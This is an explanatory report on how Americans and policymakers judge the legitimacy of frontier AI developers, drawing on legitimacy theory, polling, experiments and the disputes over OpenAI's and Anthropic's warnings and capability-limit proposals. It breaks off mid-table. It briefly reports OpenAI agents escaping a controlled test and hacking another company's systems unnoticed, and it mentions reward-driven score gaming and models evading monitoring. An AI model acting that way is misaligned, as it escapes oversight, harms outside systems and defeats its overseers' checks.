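# How the Public and Policymakers Judge the Legitimacy of Frontier AI Developers

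## What legitimacy means and who judges AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed one billion active users, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT, as CTV News reported. But in a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that Anthropic (2026) released, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make the decisions about how AI develops and how society uses it.

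Some people who use AI chatbots also distrust companies to manage AI responsibly. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 49 percent of them used AI chatbots and 59 percent distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly. These shares add up to 108 percent, so at least 8 percent of the sample did both, and the real overlap is very likely much larger.

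Using a product, trusting its maker and approving of the maker's power are different things. Someone may rely on a chatbot for every cover letter and still think that a private company should not decide how schools, offices and armies adopt AI. Social scientists call an organisation legitimate when people consider it fit for the position it holds.

### Legitimacy, trust, reputation and liking

Most research on organisational legitimacy starts from the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition of legitimacy as a general perception or assumption that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms, values, beliefs and definitions that a society has built up. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, reviewed 1,299 publications and conference papers and shortened the definition to "the perceived appropriateness of an organization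 to a social system", judged by that system's rules, values, norms and definitions. It dropped "desirable" because the word makes legitimacy harder to distinguish from status and reputation.

Perceived legitimacy is a judgement people make about an organisation as a whole. A user who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot has a complaint about a product. That complaint becomes a judgement of legitimacy only when it leads the user to a view on whether the company should hold its position.

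Trust is narrower than legitimacy. It is the willingness to rely on a company in a matter where it could do harm, for instance by giving it one's medical records. Reputation is how people rate a company against others, and liking is a favourable feeling toward it, which Deephouse and colleagues group with reputation. A company can have all three and still lack legitimacy. Deephouse and colleagues observe that many people who happily buy state lottery tickets would never bet with a bookie, even at much better odds. Suppose the bookie runs a small unlicensed firm that always pays on the day, and its regulars trust it, like it and rate it the best in town. The firm is still illegitimate, both under the law and to everyone who would never bet there.

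Surveys about AI companies usually ask about trust, worry or approval and seldom mention legitimacy, so readers have to work out which judgement an answer expresses. Anthropic's question is closer to legitimacy than the word "trust" suggests, because it concerns the role of making decisions that bind everybody. A respondent can answer no and still use Claude for tasks such as drafting a tax return.

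Deephouse and colleagues distinguish four states of legitimacy. An organisation is "accepted" when people take it for granted, "proper" when someone has recently examined it and found nothing wrong, "debated" when people actively disagree about it, and "illegitimate" when they think it should change radically or cease to exist. Most organisations are accepted most of the time. For example, shoppers accept an old food company without reflection, while a state inspector who checks it from time to time finds it proper. An outbreak of listeria would make it debated.

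In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 2026). "Debated" seems the right word for these companies' legitimacy, though it covers disputes of quite different depth. Deephouse and colleagues borrow Hirsch and Andrews's distinction between performance challenges, where critics say an organisation does its job badly, and value challenges, where they object to the job itself. A complaint that a company tests its models carelessly is a performance challenge, while a demand that nobody build such models is a value challenge, which better testing does not answer.

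Deephouse and colleagues expect debated organisations to move before long towards acceptance or rejection, because people find the middle hard to sustain. Siraz et al. (2022), in *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy*, treat the middle as more than a temporary stage. They note that scholars have mostly treated legitimacy and illegitimacy as a dichotomy, and they set out to describe what lies between the two.

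### A fact about beliefs, and a question of right

In philosophy and law, "legitimate" often means rightful, and the public could accept a company that is not in the right or reject one that is. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, quotes the legal scholar Richard Fallon on legitimacy in the factual sense, in which citizens believe, "whether warranted or not", that a claim to authority deserves respect for reasons beyond self-interest. Polls and experiments can measure whether people hold such a belief, but not whether it is warranted.

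Abiri's argument is mostly about the question of right. Anthropic trains its models on a list of principles that it wrote itself and calls a constitution. Abiri objects that the company in effect asks the public to let it make deeply consequential political choices, with no mechanism for democratic input. Abiri proposes instead a constitution that citizens would draft through hearings and assemblies, and that every frontier developer in the country would have to use in training. The objection would be just as strong if 90 percent of Americans trusted Anthropic. Nor does the public's low trust in AI companies show that the objection is sound, since the public can trust a company too much or too little.

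Abiri also holds that authority works badly when people don't believe it is legitimate, because compliance then depends on surveillance and the threat of force. So even someone who cares only about what is right has a practical reason to find out what people believe.

### One person's view and the collective verdict

A schoolteacher may think that OpenAI has no place in education but believe that other people approve of it, because the ministry has bought licences, colleagues use ChatGPT to plan lessons and the local paper treats this as normal. Bitektine and Haack (2015), in *The "Macro" and the "Micro" of Legitimacy*, describe such judgements using terms that go back to a 1975 book by Dornbusch and Scott. The teacher's own judgement concerns the company's propriety. Validity is legitimacy at the collective level, the apparent consensus that the organisation is acceptable. The teacher's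 estimate of that consensus is a validity belief, which can be mistaken.

The distinction between individual and collective judgements matters because people act on both. Bitektine and Haack, following Max Weber, note that people often comply with what they take to be valid while privately disagreeing. People also rely on the perceived consensus when forming their own views, so Bitektine and Haack model individual and collective judgements as influencing each other.

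People infer a consensus from cues because they don't observe it directly. Dornbusch and Scott identified two main types of cue, authorization and endorsement, which *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) defines for present-day research. Authorization is support from above, either from managers inside an organisation or from governments, laws and recognised experts in society at large. Endorsement is support from peers and subordinates. Either can be negative. For an AI developer, a government contract is positive authorization and a court ruling against the company is negative authorization. A colleague's recommendation is positive endorsement, and a friend's cancelled subscription is negative endorsement.

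The institutions that broadcast such cues reach their verdicts in different ways. Bitektine and Haack argue that the verdict in the media depends on share of voice, because the view people meet most often looks like the accepted one. Governments confer validity through the decisions of regulators and legislators, and courts do so through judgments that set precedents. Experts, watchdogs and interest groups mostly have to work through the media, governments or courts.

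With AI in the United States the cues conflict. In October 2026, as the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) recounts, 64 percent of adults called the pace of AI development too fast, while President Trump resisted slowing it down for fear of losing ground to China. A citizen who follows the news therefore sees the highest office in the country on the side of speed and most fellow citizens against it. (Both cues concern the industry's pace, which is not quite the same as the standing of any one company.)

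### Three grounds and two modes of judgement

People give different kinds of reasons for approving or disapproving of a company. The most widely used account of these reasons is *An Integrative Model of Legitimacy Judgments* (2011), in which the management scholar Leigh Plunkett Tost argues that individuals judge legitimacy along instrumental, relational and moral dimensions.

The instrumental ground for legitimacy is benefit. In *Ghost Framing Theory*, an article on start-ups and their investors, Nyilasy (2026) describes this as whether a venture will create value. People judging an AI company on this ground ask whether it benefits them or people like them. An accountant, for example, might consider whether the model saves three hours of work a week and whether the company's next product will make them redundant.

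People who judge a developer on moral grounds ask whether it acts rightly or fairly. They may approve of it because it publishes its safety tests, even if they gain nothing from AI, or disapprove because it trained its models on books without asking the writers, despite being delighted with its products.

The relational ground is harder to define, and sources differ somewhat on it. Nyilasy describes it as a judgement of warmth and trustworthiness. Deephouse and colleagues, who include Tost, describe it as the effect an organisation has on a person's identity and self-worth. Their definition is preferable because Tost helped write it and because it keeps legitimacy separate from trust. For example, an illustrator may feel that an image generator treats a craft of twenty years as raw material. The illustrator is judging whether the company takes people like them seriously, and neither payment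 nor proof that the training was lawful would fully address that concern. Deephouse and colleagues are unsure whether the relational ground is a separate criterion or a process through which people apply all the others.

Tost's second distinction is between two modes of judgement that involve different amounts of thought. In the passive mode, people adopt whatever cues their surroundings offer, quickly and without effort. In the evaluative mode, they examine the organisation along the three dimensions. She describes three stages, in which people form a judgement, use it without further thought, and reassess it when an event or shock gives them reason to. In her theory, people can form a judgement in either mode, but they always reassess it in the evaluative mode.

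An office worker who uses ChatGPT because their employer installed it is in the passive mode regarding OpenAI's legitimacy. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had noticed at first, The Straits Times reported. A worker who reads that story may ask for the first time what sort of company OpenAI is and who gave it permission.

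Some of the gap between heavy use and low trust may come from the same people judging in two of Tost's modes. People can use AI every day without judging the company behind it, but a pollster who asks who should decide on AI prompts them to judge it. This is a conjecture. A survey that asked about both use and trust would show that the same people give both answers, but not why.

### Who judges, and how much they can see

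Anyone who judges an organisation's legitimacy is an evaluator. Citizens are the largest group, and the polls mostly measure their views. Officials, legislators and judges are fewer, but they can enforce their judgements. Deephouse and colleagues point out that a state can close an organisation it considers illegitimate, whereas an individual can only stay away from it. Journalists and experts pass their judgements on to everyone else. Investors, employees and protest movements are also evaluators.

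These evaluators apply different standards. An official may look first at whether a developer complies with the law, and a parent at what its chatbot tells a fourteen-year-old. Deephouse and colleagues list four kinds of criteria: regulatory, pragmatic, moral and cultural-cognitive. The last means roughly that an organisation fits familiar categories and so makes sense to people. They add that the criteria emerge from negotiation between organisations and the people around them. The AI industry is young, so much of that negotiation is still going on, and there is no settled picture of a well-run AI laboratory.

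Frontier AI developers are unusual to judge because outsiders can rarely check what they say about their own models, while the companies themselves warn that the technology could do grave harm. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10 percent, according to The Straits Times, and leaders of frontier developers have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents had followed the news of such calls. People can interpret the warnings as candour, a confession or advertising, and cannot tell from the wording alone which interpretation is right.

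### What a poll, a vignette experiment and a conjoint experiment can show

A poll measures how common an answer is to one wording of a question at one time. For Anthropic's large and careful survey, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. It set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity in every state and weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error is 0.6 percentage points for the country and as much as 9.1 for Wyoming.

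That margin covers only random sampling error, and the wording of a question can change a result by much more. The survey counted respondents as "worried" if they marked any of the top four points on a five-point scale, so the 64 percent who worried about job losses include people who were only mildly worried. Respondents could pick at most three hopes from a list of 17. Anthropic itself warns against comparing the figures for worries and hopes.

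Small changes between polls also warrant caution. Reuters/Ipsos polls found that the share of Americans who see AI as bad for society rose from 36 percent in August 2026 to 39 percent in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The rise by itself is therefore weak evidence that opinion changed.

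Polls are weakest at showing causes. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who never use AI. Experience with AI may make people less worried, or less worried people may take up AI sooner or hold jobs that AI threatens less. Anthropic lists several possible explanations and thinks the truth is probably a mixture, but the percentages cannot distinguish between them.

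An experiment can do better here because the researcher decides what each respondent sees. In a vignette experiment, people read a short description of an organisation and judge it, and the researcher varies the details at random. If people who read that the authorities criticised the organisation rate it lower than those who read that the authorities backed it, the authorities' opinion caused the difference, since on average nothing else differs between the groups. Thaler and colleagues ran two such experiments in Germany, with 663 and 1,203 participants. They described organisations running a public participation process and a COVID-19 testing and vaccination facility, and varied what authorities and peers thought of the organisation and whether it was public or private. Positive cues led to higher ratings than negative ones, and endorsement mattered more, relative to authorization, than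 the researchers had expected. The strongest and most consistent influence was whether the organisation seemed like the kind that should do such work.

Results like these show a mechanism but do not measure how many people hold a view. Participants also had never heard of the invented vaccination centre, whereas most people have already heard something about OpenAI. Applying the German findings to AI companies is therefore an inference. The effect plausibly runs in the same general direction, but its size is uncertain.

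A conjoint experiment varies many features at once and asks people to choose between options. A respondent might see two imaginary AI developers side by side and say which is more acceptable, based on their ownership, military work, safety record and whether outsiders audit their models. After collecting thousands of such choices, the researcher compares how often people pick developers with and without a given feature. In an invented example, if people chose audited developers in 58 percent of their pairings and unaudited ones in 42 percent, an audit would raise the chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged over everything else in the descriptions. The method suits questions about trade-offs and mixed signals. Claes, Siraz and De Castro (2025), in *Establishing Legitimacy*, used conjoint experiments to study how people judge propriety when several validity cues may contradict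 one another.

The estimate depends on which features are listed, so a study that leaves out military work cannot show that it matters. A forced choice also has a drawback particular to legitimacy, because respondents must pick a company even if they think neither should exist. Their choices measure a company's standing relative to a rival, which is closer to reputation. Researchers who want to know whether people find any of the options acceptable have to ask that separately.

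## What people think AI companies want

Most people can't test what an AI company says about its models, but they can form a view of why it says it. Psychologists call this perceived reason an attributed motive. The motive is extrinsic if people think the company acts for its own reward, such as profit or influence, and intrinsic if they think it acts for the sake of the cause. Most experiments on attributed motives concern the good works of ordinary firms, not AI companies.

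### How a company's gain counts against it

*How Do Individuals Judge Organizational Legitimacy* (Jahn, Eichhorn and Brühl, 2020) reports a vignette experiment on corporate activities that benefit society. Participants attributed more extrinsic motives to the firm when an activity also benefited the firm. Those who attributed more extrinsic motives to the firm found it less credible and less legitimate.

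Suppose a company gives a free chatbot to every school in a city. One group of readers learns only that pupils' marks improve. Another also learns that most pupils become paying customers when they leave school. On this model, the second group will think worse of the company, even though the pupils do equally well in both versions. The likely reason is what the psychologist Harold Kelley, in the early 1970s, called discounting. When an act has several plausible causes, people give each of them less weight, so readers who can explain the gift by profit no longer need to assume generosity.

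Statisticians call this a mediation model, because the firm's gain affects the verdict by way of something in between. Let *a* be the effect of the gain on attributed extrinsic motives, and *b* the effect of those motives on legitimacy among people who read the same description. Then:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

This example uses invented numbers and ratings from 1 to 7. Reading about the firm's gain raises the rating of extrinsic motives by 1.2 points, and each extra point on that rating lowers the legitimacy rating by 0.4 points. The indirect effect on legitimacy is 1.2 × (−0.4) = −0.48 points.

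Extrinsic motives can reduce legitimacy partly by reducing credibility. If each point of extrinsic motive lowers credibility by 0.5, and each point of credibility raises legitimacy by 0.6, then lower credibility accounts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the 0.4 drop in legitimacy. The other 0.1 comes from distaste for the motive itself. In this example, a company that could prove everything it said would regain most, but not all, of the lost legitimacy.

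The gain may also help the firm in other ways. For example, readers might think that a programme that pays for itself will last longer. If that is worth 0.2 points, the total effect shrinks to −0.48 + 0.2 = −0.28.

Such experiments give stronger evidence that reading about a firm's gain affects how people rate its motives (*a*) than that those ratings affect judgements of its legitimacy (*b*). Researchers randomise who reads about the gain, but they don't randomise the motive ratings, which participants supply themselves. Someone who dislikes big business may call a firm both selfish and illegitimate without either judgement causing the other.

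### Self-interest that people accept

Other research suggests that people tolerate a good deal of self-interest from companies. Forehand and Grier (2003), in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, varied how obviously a firm stood to gain and what reasons it gave. Participants rated the firm lowest when it plainly stood to gain but claimed to act only for the public, and less harshly when it admitted the gain. Forehand and Grier concluded that people mind the apparent deception more than the self-interest.

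Ellen, Webb and Mohr (2006), in *Building Corporate Associations*, divided motives more finely. Consumers in their study distinguished a firm that acts on its values from one that does good as part of its business strategy, one that exploits a cause, and one that gives in to pressure from customers, staff or shareholders. Most attributed a mixture of these motives. They responded well when they saw values or strategy as the motive, even though strategy is self-interested, and badly when they saw exploitation or yielding to pressure.

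These findings conflict less with those of Jahn and colleagues than they appear to. Jahn and colleagues studied the effect of a firm benefiting from a good deed, while Forehand and Grier studied the effect of being open about the benefit. A firm could lose some legitimacy by profiting from a good deed and lose more by denying that it profits. The outcomes also differ, since Ellen, Webb and Mohr studied how people respond as consumers, and a frontier AI developer is asking people for more than their business.

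The kind of self-interest a company admits may also matter. In *Serving the Purpose*, Zebregs and Moratis (2017) distinguish a direct self-serving motive, higher profit, from an indirect one, a better image, and examine whether stating either can make a company more credible. AI companies routinely admit to the profit motive, since they sell subscriptions and publish their revenue. They are much less likely to say that they published a safety report to look responsible.

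People can also come to credit companies with better motives. Ernst, Kunz and colleagues (2025) asked 300 participants to act as small investors and judge a firm's social responsibility reports. A good record and outside assurance of the reports made participants more likely to think the firm was acting on its values and to believe what it disclosed.

### The motives people attribute to AI companies

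In May 2026 CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 American adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes. The table gives the percentage who answered yes.

| Purpose | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace human workers with AI | 78 | 83 | 79 | 71 | 72 | 80 |
| Give themselves more power | 78 | 83 | 77 | 75 | 71 | 79 |
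| Make scientific and medical advances | 71 | 70 | 68 | 79 | 65 | 79 |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68 | 65 | 62 | 76 | 68 | 68 |

At least 49 percent of the sample attributed both good and bad purposes to AI companies, since 78 percent thought the companies wanted power and 71 percent thought they wanted to advance science and medicine. This resembles the mixed motives that Ellen, Webb and Mohr found, and it goes against the idea that the public sees AI companies as simply greedy. Party makes less difference than one might expect. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to credit the companies with good purposes, but three quarters of Republicans still thought the companies wanted more power.

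CBS News described power and the replacement of workers as the "top motives" in the public's eyes. Those were the most widely recognised purposes, but not necessarily the ones people think matter most to the companies. Someone who answered yes to all four might believe that curing disease comes first and power is a by-product, or the reverse. The four figures span only ten points, and some people agree with almost anything a pollster puts to them, which would push all four up. The margin of error is 2.7 points for the full sample and roughly six for the youngest group.

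The list also left out profit, which is a company's most ordinary motive and the one that consumers in the earlier research forgave most easily when they saw it as strategy. The option "Give themselves more power" is closer to exploitation. If that comparison holds, the 78 percent who chose it should worry AI companies more than 78 percent choosing profit would.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 US adults whether they believed that people or organisations who represent their interests were leading AI development. According to its report *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 5 percent said yes, 47 percent said no and 46 percent said they did not know enough to say. Quinnipiac's trend figures show that a year earlier 5 percent had said yes, 37 percent had said no and 54 percent had not known. Opposition therefore seems to have grown mainly among people who previously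 had no view, although each poll questioned different people.

Quinnipiac let respondents say they didn't know, and nearly half did. This casts some doubt on the CBS figures, because CBS reported only yes and no answers. Some of the 78 percent who told CBS that AI companies want power may not hold that opinion firmly.

People who say they know more about AI are more likely to have a view, and that view is usually negative. Among those who claimed to know a great deal, 64 percent felt unrepresented and 9 percent felt represented. Among those who claimed to know hardly anything, 29 percent felt unrepresented and 1 percent felt represented. But among people who took a side, about 12 percent of those who claimed to know the most felt represented, compared with about 3 percent of those who claimed to know the least, so the results don't simply show that knowledge causes distrust. Both shares are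 low and come from small subgroups.

Saying that a company doesn't represent your interests is also a weaker claim than saying it has bad motives. Hardly anyone would say that their refrigerator's manufacturer represents their interests, and few people hold that against the company. The claim becomes a complaint about legitimacy when people think a company is making decisions on their behalf, as many think AI companies are.

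### Candour, marketing or an attempt to shape the rules

In the usual experiment on motives, a firm does something attractive and may profit from it. When a company warns the public about its own product, however, the obvious effect is bad for business. Under Kelley's augmentation principle, people attribute an act more to conviction when it hurts the actor. A warning should therefore look sincere unless people can see how the company benefits. Critics of AI companies say that a warning may advertise how powerful the product is, or may lead governments to adopt rules that hurt competitors.

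In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X alone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given similar warnings for years with much less effect. Axios remarks that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up development, critics hear hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". Coxon had given up his job to speak, so it was harder to see what he gained. But people in Washington were already nervous because OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face that summer, and this may explain the reaction just as well as Coxon's resignation does.

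The best evidence for candour is that some warnings come with sacrifices or with admissions that a publicist would leave out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab, including his own, had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI also paused part of its work on frontier models after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios points out that labs see their models weeks before the public does, so a warning that sounds exaggerated to outsiders may be an honest report of what insiders have seen. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), the journalist Reed Albergotti judged from long experience of corporate spin that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark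 "aren't faking it".

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text.) The commentary site Tech Trenches argues in *Same Song, New Ticker* that the announcement was marketing, objecting that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. The company's products still came out on schedule, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement.

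The share price is the weakest part of this argument. Index funds had to buy the stock that day whatever Amodei wrote, and Tech Trenches admits that it cannot separate their effect from his. Its point about checking is much stronger, but it also notes, as evidence on the other side, that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the filing before its share sale, which listed slower progress and lost revenue among the risks. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that the company delayed something. Anthropic described the delay to investors as a cost and to everyone else as a sign of responsibility, and both descriptions may well be accurate.

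Others suspect the companies of seeking regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to their own advantage, for instance by supporting requirements that only large firms can afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Clark of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Marcus, in *Dario takes it on the chin*, describes similar worries that Anthropic wants to hold back its competitors. Those worries grew when much of the industry publicly supported open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, and Anthropic did not.

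Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported policies that slow down frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he also wants rules that constrain the frontier companies' power and leave room for open-weight models. If this account of Anthropic's record is accurate, it rebuts the crudest charge, that the company wants to shut out small competitors, because it would hardly ask for rules that favour them. Anthropic could still benefit from the rules it supports in a subtler way. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next. This would bind Anthropic too, but a company near the front loses less by waiting if its competitors have to wait as well.

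Critics have accused OpenAI of the opposite, wanting too little regulation rather than too much. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI published policy ideas in April 2026, critics called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of the proposals, including auditing and incident reporting, but pointed to the lobbying that OpenAI's executives support. Critics of both companies look beyond the published words and ask who would gain.

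A person can hold more than one of these readings at once. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are truly worried but still calls the company hypocritical, because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can handle. Proof of sincerity will not win over someone who agrees with him, because he objects to the company continuing to build AI.

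Claims Journal reported that in November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Critics can use these warnings whether or not the leaders meant them, by arguing that the leaders are either knowingly building something dangerous or misleading the public. It is unclear whether a court will accept such an argument. But the suit does count somewhat against the view that the warnings are marketing, since advertising a product this way risks prompting a court to halt it.

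### The proposal to limit capabilities

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit its capabilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than surrender human control.

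The main measure would be perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. On 22 November, Pachocki had already published the scores of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onward. On the logarithmic scale he used, they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at around 0.76, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

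Several facts suggest that the proposal is candid. Labs usually treat such figures as trade secrets, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them shows competitors where OpenAI stands. People with no obvious reason to flatter the company also praised the release. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi thanks OpenAI for releasing the data "at a real cost to itself" and quotes similar praise from staff at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

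OpenAI was also fairly open about what it would gain. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that common standards would let companies keep building more capable models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. In Forehand and Grier's terms, this is an admitted benefit, which ought to do less harm than a denial. Altman, however, wrote on X that he loves technology, "but I love people more". Because his company has so much to gain, that declaration is close to the kind that did worst in Forehand and Grier's experiment.

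The proposal also gives reasons for suspicion. InfoCom, drawing on TechCrunch, notes that it does not settle who would enforce the limits, and that outsiders cannot verify the scores because they come from OpenAI's internal code. The proposal appeared a few hours after Amodei set out his own ideas for legislation. OpenAI also cited its September decision to pause the training of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". TechCrunch connects that pause with a series of security incidents, so the pause was also a response to OpenAI's own failures, though OpenAI presents it as a sacrifice.

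Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He praised OpenAI for sharing the data but argued that a limit on pretraining scores would miss much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks and can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining score. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining scores, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) pretraining score of 0.876 but scored only 137 on the index. A limit based on pretraining alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

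Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure, and that it would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores when the rewards are badly designed. He preferred a combination of checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version of this delay.

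Kaplan's central objection doesn't depend on his motives, though a cynic can say that each company likes its own limits best. The pretraining scores for the OpenAI models are OpenAI's own, and anyone can see that they don't track the capability scores, unless Anthropic's index is badly wrong. Pachocki had conceded that the measure misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Specialists can judge this argument on its merits, but most citizens can't and will probably ask who benefits instead. That is hard to answer here because labs train on different data and divide text differently, which makes their perplexity scores difficult to compare. No outsider can easily tell which company a common limit would stop first.

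Kaplan's reply included Anthropic's pretraining results back to the first Claude of 2023, including those of three unreleased models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the newest, from November, scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A safety researcher may value this as rare openness about how fast the technology is moving, while an investor may take it as good news about the next product.

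### Amodei's explanation of the distrust

By August 2026 some critics were blaming Amodei for turning the public against AI, according to Fortune (2026). In a long post on X, he agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings from him or other leaders were the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of always "cooking up some new way to screw them over". In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei traces this distrust back decades and calls AI only the latest case. He thinks that advertising will not help, because most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, but that actually curing cancer would. He calls the failure so far to deliver on such promises the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own.

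Some evidence suggests that the distrust is general. Common Dreams (2026) describes a CNBC poll in which more than two thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust the heads of seven technology companies to expand AI responsibly. The seven included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had just published a manifesto against gloomy forecasts about AI. If warnings were the main cause of distrust, people would probably trust the optimists more, unless the warnings had damaged trust in the whole industry. Russell Brandom, a TechCrunch editor whom Common Dreams quotes, argues that people remember what social media did and so do not believe technology executives who promise that the next product will be good for society. His account is compatible with Amodei's, but it puts more of the blame on the technology industry and less on a general mood.

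Distrust that goes back decades cannot by itself explain a rapid change. According to Quinnipiac University, the share of Americans who felt that the leaders of AI development do not represent them rose by ten points in one year. People may have extended old suspicions to AI as they heard more about it, or the companies' recent conduct may have created new ones, and the poll cannot distinguish between these explanations. The CBS poll also counts against one detail of Amodei's account. In that poll, 71 percent agreed that AI companies are trying to bring about medical progress, which would be odd if most people thought the talk of such progress was merely deceptive. People seem to believe that the companies have this good purpose but suspect that they have other purposes too.

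According to Ma, Amodei also argued that being honest about risks loses no more public trust than ignoring them, and may even gain some. Forehand and Grier's result suggests the same, but they studied firms that admitted to self-interest, which is different from admitting to danger. Someone who hears that a product might kill them may believe the speaker completely and still want the company shut down.

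The post also had an audience of investors. Anthropic was then preparing a share listing that its backers expected to value it at $2 trillion, and The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* observes that the valuation depended on the results Amodei was promising. On Jahn and colleagues' model, people who notice this should discount the promise. The consumers Ellen, Webb and Mohr studied might have been more forgiving, since most people would accept curing a disease as a strategy for making money.

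## What makes an AI company believable

Altman wants the public to believe that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and Amodei wants people to believe that AI will cure diseases. How people respond depends partly on the motives they attribute to the speaker and partly on what else they know about the company. Researchers commonly divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence, following a 1995 article by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. A company has ability if it can do what it sets out to do, integrity if it acts on moral principles, and benevolence if it acts for the good of others.

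Credibility rests mostly on ability and integrity. If a company says its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, the claim could be false because the company is lying or because it tested the model badly. Benevolence matters in a different way, since someone can believe everything a company says and still think it doesn't care about people like them.

### An experiment with unnamed AI companies

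*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) tested which features make people trust a company that produces AI. The features came from Bedué and Fritzsche, who had interviewed decision-makers in the industry and split the three parts of trustworthiness into smaller ones. The experiment used one feature for benevolence (attention to society), one for integrity (the standards a company follows) and three for ability (training data, reliability and transparency). Counting transparency as ability is debatable, because many people would see a company's willingness to explain itself as a sign of honesty. The results are therefore better evidence about the five features than about the three parts.

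Each of the five features had three levels, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible companies. The researchers divided these into nine sets of 27, and each of the 600 participants graded one set, producing the 16,200 grades used in the analysis. Participants first graded 13 practice descriptions without knowing that these would not count. Every description listed only the five features, with no company name, product or story.

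The table shows how many points each level added to the grade, compared with the lowest level of the same feature.

| Feature | Lowest level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains nothing about how its AI works | Selective explanations: +0.873 | Full explanations: +1.817 |
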